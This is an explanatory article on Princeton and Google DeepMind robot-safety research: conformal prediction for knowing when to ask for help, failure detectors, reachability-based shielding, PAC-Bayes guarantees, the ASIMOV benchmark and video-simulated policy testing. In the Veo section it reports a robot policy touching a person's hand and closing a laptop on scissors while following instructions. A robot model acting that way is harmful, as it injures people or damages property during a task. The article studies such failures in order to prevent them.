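Majumdar's lab also worked on KnowNo's limitations. KnowNo lets the user set one error rate and then asks as many questions as that rate requires. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user limit several risks at once, such as the chance of failure and the chance of asking for help.

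Their robot predicts what the person wants and plans an action for each possibility. It asks for help only when the remaining possibilities lead to different actions. For example, if someone is sorting toys and food into bins, the robot may not know whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", but it doesn't need to ask where to put a carrot because the carrot goes into the same bin either way.

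Lidard and colleagues set the confidence threshold by trying many combinations of thresholds and model settings on the calibration cases. For each combination, they test the hypothesis that a risk exceeds its limit, and they keep the combinations for which they can reject it. They can then choose a more or less independent robot, though some pairs of limits are impossible to meet together. They report that their method needs 5 to 30% less human help than baseline methods.

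Sometimes the robot can find the missing information itself instead of asking a person. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), led by Ren, a robot moves through a building to answer a question about it. The robot uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to help choose where to look and to estimate confidence in each answer. Conformal prediction calibrates that confidence so the robot can decide when to stop exploring. *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit's work on obstacle detection, addresses a related weakness, errors in what the robot sees.

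Other researchers, including Mullen and Manocha, have studied whether the proposed actions are feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's possible actions after another model has predicted their results. Its score penalises leaving out any suitable action, so that the robot asks about all the plausible ones instead of guessing what the person meant.

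The evidence for these planners comes from simulations, written scenarios and research robots. CoFineLLM's physical demonstration, for example, used a small TurtleBot in a miniature town. For home use, Ren and colleagues suggested that a robot could collect calibration cases by interacting with its owner, but this would demand a lot of the owner's time. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

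### What did not start with KnowNo

Work from Kantaros's group has the clearest link to KnowNo. Wang, He and Kantaros adapted their proofs from KnowNo and credit it as the first work to show how conformal prediction can determine when a robot needs a person's help. But roboticists were already using conformal prediction before KnowNo. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting faults, predicting trajectories and planning around moving obstacles, including Dixit's 2022 paper. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who a few months earlier had applied conformal prediction to language models answering multiple-choice questions.

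*CovNav* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to robots searching for objects, describes KnowNo and *Explore until Confident* separately from the research on moving obstacles. Many other papers cite KnowNo, from *ENCP* (2026), on robots that follow spoken or written directions, to *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents for businesses. A citation alone does not show that a paper uses KnowNo's method.

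### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

KnowNo isn't easy to apply to vision-language-action models because they output movements directly rather than choosing from a short list of written options. For these models, researchers have instead used conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm during a task.

*SAFE* (2025) is an influential example. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), SAFE trains a small network on the robot model's internal signals, using runs that ended in success or failure. The network produces a failure score throughout the run. Conformal prediction then uses successful runs to set an alarm threshold, which varies over time because a normal run may look riskier at some moments than at others. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same method and traces it to 2021 statistical work by Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini. SAFE is more directly linked to Princeton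 by its use of research software, since it cites Ren's public reimplementation of a robot model from Physical Intelligence.

The guarantee also differs. A threshold set for a 10% error rate limits false alarms to about one in ten successful runs. It doesn't limit the share of failures the detector misses, because calibration uses only successful runs. Farid's earlier PAC-Bayes method could limit both.

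Another difficulty is that FailureSpot calibrates its alarm on familiar tasks and then tests it on new ones, where the standard guarantee no longer applies. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector had to identify which of five kinds of failure was occurring on a real robot. Its accuracy was 54 to 57% on familiar tasks, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data, but only 13 to 22% on new tasks, where random guessing would achieve 20%.

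## What has Majumdar done with Jaime Fisac and with Google DeepMind?

Majumdar's main project with Jaime Fisac, another Princeton roboticist, gave a robot a second policy that takes over while it can still prevent a collision. He has worked with Google DeepMind on forecasting failures in situations too numerous or too dangerous to test on real robots.

### Fisac and shielding

Fisac directs Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory and worked on self-driving cars at Waymo before joining the university in 2020. A robot's model of the world will differ from reality somewhere, however carefully engineers build it. Fisac warned in Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero* that this gap is "going to show up at the least convenient time".

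Fisac's approach identifies the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. At 12 metres from the wall it can safely carry on for a moment, but at 9 metres a crash is inevitable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis finds the boundary between safe and unsafe states for more complicated systems.

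Engineers can then let the robot's ordinary policy run and override it only when its next action would cross the boundary. Roboticists call this shielding. The idea originated outside Majumdar's lab. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites earlier papers for it by Fisac and colleagues and by Alshiekh and colleagues. The exact calculation needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, which is hard to provide for a robot that navigates unfamiliar rooms with a camera.

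### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained a neural network to estimate the boundary from camera images, and then used a PAC-Bayes bound to certify the whole system. Their robot has a task policy, which heads for a target, and a backup policy, which only tries to stay clear of obstacles. A safety critic decides between them. For each action that the task policy proposes, the critic estimates V, the closest the robot will come to any obstacle if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. With the signs flipped so that larger numbers are safer, the critic learns from this equation:

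V = (1 − γ) × d + γ × min(d, best V at the next step)

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future distances count towards the critic's value V. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a chair, and the proposed action leads to a position from which even the safest driving brings it within 0.08 metres. With γ = 1, V is 0.08, so the backup policy takes over if the required margin is 0.10. With γ = 0.8, V would be 0.164 and the robot would carry on, because its present distance raises V. Training starts with γ at 0.8, so that the critic learns about immediate dangers first, and gradually raises it towards 1.

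Earlier safety critics learned from a yes-or-no record of collisions. Training the critic on distances lets it learn from near misses as well. Across five test settings, the method had 4 to 77% fewer safety violations during training and 26 to 54% fewer in deployment than baseline methods.

The training has two stages before the robot enters the real world:

1. In the Sim stage, the robot practises in 100 simple rooms or 500 furnished ones, all simulated, so collisions do no harm. The two policies train together, and shielding comes in gradually. The task policy also receives a list of random numbers, and it earns a reward for taking recognisably different routes when the numbers differ. As in Ren's earlier work on imitation learning, the distribution of these lists serves as the PAC-Bayes prior.
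2. In the Lab stage, the robot practises in rooms like those where it will work, with shielding always on. Training now adjusts only the distribution of lists. The researchers then calculate the bound.
3. In the Real stage, the robot enters new rooms, which the bound assumes come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

The name "Lab" is slightly misleading because the researchers simulated this stage too. A reasonably tight bound needs at least a few hundred environments, which is more than a university group can easily build.

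The table gives results after Lab training in 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts and furniture. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches its target without a collision. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence. SQRL is a rival method with a critic that learns from collisions.

| | PAC-Bayes with shielding | PAC-Bayes alone | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success (at least) | 70.1% | 29.7% | none |
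| Success in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success on the real robot | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Guaranteed collision-free runs (at least) | 70.8% | 30.4% | none |
| Collision-free runs in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Collision-free runs on the real robot | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Shielding more than doubled the guaranteed success rate in furnished rooms, partly because PAC-Bayes alone did unusually badly there, worse than an ordinary single policy. Hsu and colleagues suspect that trying many different routes without a shield caused so many collisions that the robot learned little. In the simple rooms the improvement was smaller, from 73.5% to 87.6%.

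The real robot was a four-legged Ghost Spirit, which made three runs in each of ten places in a Princeton engineering building. Its results agree with the bound but don't test it severely, because the researchers chose places that resembled the training rooms. With only 30 runs per method, the lead over SQRL in successes could be due to chance.

Even with the learned shield, the robot collided in about a fifth of the new simulated rooms. The success rate rose from 67.8% to 78.6% when the safety margin was widened from 0.05 to 0.10, but fell to 76.2% at 0.15. In one simulated room, the widest margin led the backup policy to steer the robot away from its target and trap it near a wall. In one of the real rooms, the shield kept turning the robot away from the middle, and the robot never reached the target. *Shield-Loco* (2026), which develops a safety filter for legged robots, describes learned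 shields of this kind as strong in conditions like those they were trained in but vulnerable in others.

The project combined methods from two labs. The reachability-based learning builds on papers that Fisac and colleagues published in 2019 and 2021, and the bound comes from Majumdar's *PAC-Bayes Control*. Hsu and Nguyen were Fisac's doctoral students, and Ren was Majumdar's. Hsu and Ren contributed equally, and Majumdar and Fisac contributed equally as advisers. The acknowledgements list funding for Ren and Majumdar from the Toyota Research Institute, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, but no grant shared with Fisac.

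Anoop Sonar, who co-authored *PAC-Bayes Control* with Majumdar, is among the alumni of Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab. Kaiqu Liang, one of Fisac's students, later built introspective planning on top of KnowNo. Fisac is also a core faculty member of Princeton Robotics, which Majumdar co-directs.

### From KnowNo to forecasting failures

KnowNo was a joint project between Princeton and Google DeepMind. Ren and Majumdar held both affiliations, and the 14 authors also included Andy Zeng, Dorsa Sadigh and Sumeet Singh. According to Ren, the paper won the best student paper award at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. Sadigh later worked with Ren and Majumdar on *Explore until Confident*, and Singh joined Majumdar's next safety project at Google DeepMind.

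Majumdar led that project while on sabbatical at the company. It dealt with distribution shift, which the standard guarantees don't cover. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects. It succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions and did roughly as well with a person standing close to the table. But changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate to about 10%.

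The researchers wanted to forecast such effects without running the robot in the new conditions:

1. An image editor alters 100 photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person or making the light blue. A vision-language model rejects edits that don't match the request.
2. The policy processes each edited photograph, and software measures how far the policy's internal representation of it lies from those of the training images.
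3. The software flags a photograph if this distance exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the share of normal photographs flagged matches the policy's normal failure rate, about 35% here.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited photographs that the software doesn't flag. If it flags 80 out of 100, the forecast is 20%.

They checked the forecasts for two policies under 12 changes, using more than 500 real runs. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The measured success rates were uncertain by a similar amount, because each condition had only about 20 real runs. The forecast rankings had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

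The forecasts were accurate enough to be useful. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was forecast to do worst. The new data raised the policy's success rate two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours.

The method uses conformal prediction to limit how often the software flags normal images, but its forecasts have no guarantee. The experiments only partly support the hypothesis that unusual images are linked to failed grasps. When the researchers used real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones, the average errors were still 20 and 21 points, though with a fifth as many images. The method also can't predict the effect of something the cameras don't show, such as an object's extra weight.

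### Testing common sense

A robot can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asks, for example by serving peanuts to a person who is allergic to them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic safety" for avoiding such harms. Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable.

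They made the image questions from ordinary scenes of homes and offices. One model proposed a hazard, and an image editor added it to the scene. The same model also wrote good and bad instructions for several contexts. Picking up a chainsaw, for example, suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing a dinner table. Other questions came from 338,265 injury reports that American hospitals filed in 2023. The full collection contains about 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, so it provides much less evidence about agreement with people than its size suggests.

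The same process produces a constitution, a list of rules that goes into the model's prompt. To improve a rule, a language model invents a case in which the rule goes wrong and then amends the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so an amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead. Amendments raised one generated constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions and models with no constitution.

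That still leaves disagreement in about one case in six. Sermanet and colleagues say the constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. They also propose a separate, secure "safety brain" to check every instruction before the robot acts, but did not build it. Majumdar co-authored ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 extension that adds videos and questions about physical constraints.

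*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Veo, Google's video generator, to simulate how a robot will carry out an instruction, which judging the instruction in advance doesn't reveal. Majumdar was one of 22 authors. The team trained Veo further on robot data so that it takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates what the cameras would see next. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. *Predictive Red Teaming* had examined only the first moment of each run.

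They compared these videos with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. It also predicted which changes would hurt the best policy most. Extra soft toys on the table did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The videos also showed one reason for many failures: the robot reached for a more familiar object than the one requested, such as a banana instead of a pink brush.

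The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. Both happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props.

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the predictions are better for comparing policies than for estimating how often a robot will succeed. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, especially when the robot handled small things. People had to score every run, and the simulator could not yet produce consistent videos of a minute or more.

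### Proofs, overrides and forecasts

| Kind of assurance | What it provides | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | A limit on the average failure rate, with a stated confidence | New environments that come from the same distribution as the training ones |
| Learned override | An intervention when a particular action looks dangerous | An accurate safety critic and a competent backup policy |
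| Benchmark | A score for a model's judgement | Questions that resemble the dangers the robot will meet |
| Forecast | A ranking of policies or conditions, and examples of failures | Realistic edited images or videos |

The main advantage of forecasts over proofs is that researchers can study a wider range of cases. They can study hazards, such as a hand beside a block or scissors in a laptop, without endangering anyone. They can also test conditions that differ from the training data and study large policies that someone else has trained.

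Proofs also require many more training environments when failures must be rare. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Proving a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 would require about 214,000 training environments without a single failure, even with the tighter PAC-Bayes bound, assuming a divergence of 10 and 99% confidence. Hsu and colleagues thought their method was better suited to companies with large test sites or fleets than to university labs.

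The drawback is that nobody can say in advance how wrong a forecast might be. An average error of 10 points over 12 tested conditions sets no limit on the error in a thirteenth. If a search finds no dangerous behaviour, the robot may be safe, or the video generator may be unable to depict the relevant accident. A benchmark score is an even weaker guide to how often a robot will fail, because it depends on which questions the researchers chose and the test doesn't require the robot to move.

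These methods can work together. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real combines a proved bound with an unproved shield, so the bound accounts for the shield's mistakes as long as conditions stay the same. An imperfect simulator can still contribute to a reliable estimate if researchers also run some of the same scenes on a real robot. For example, if the simulator predicts 50% success over 1,000 scenes, and the real robot succeeds 12 percentage points more often than predicted in 50 of them chosen at random, the corrected estimate is 62%. The 50 real runs determine most of its margin of error, and the estimate covers only scenes like those in the sample. Snyder, Dixit and Majumdar co-wrote, with others, a 2025 paper on evaluating robots with imperfect simulators.
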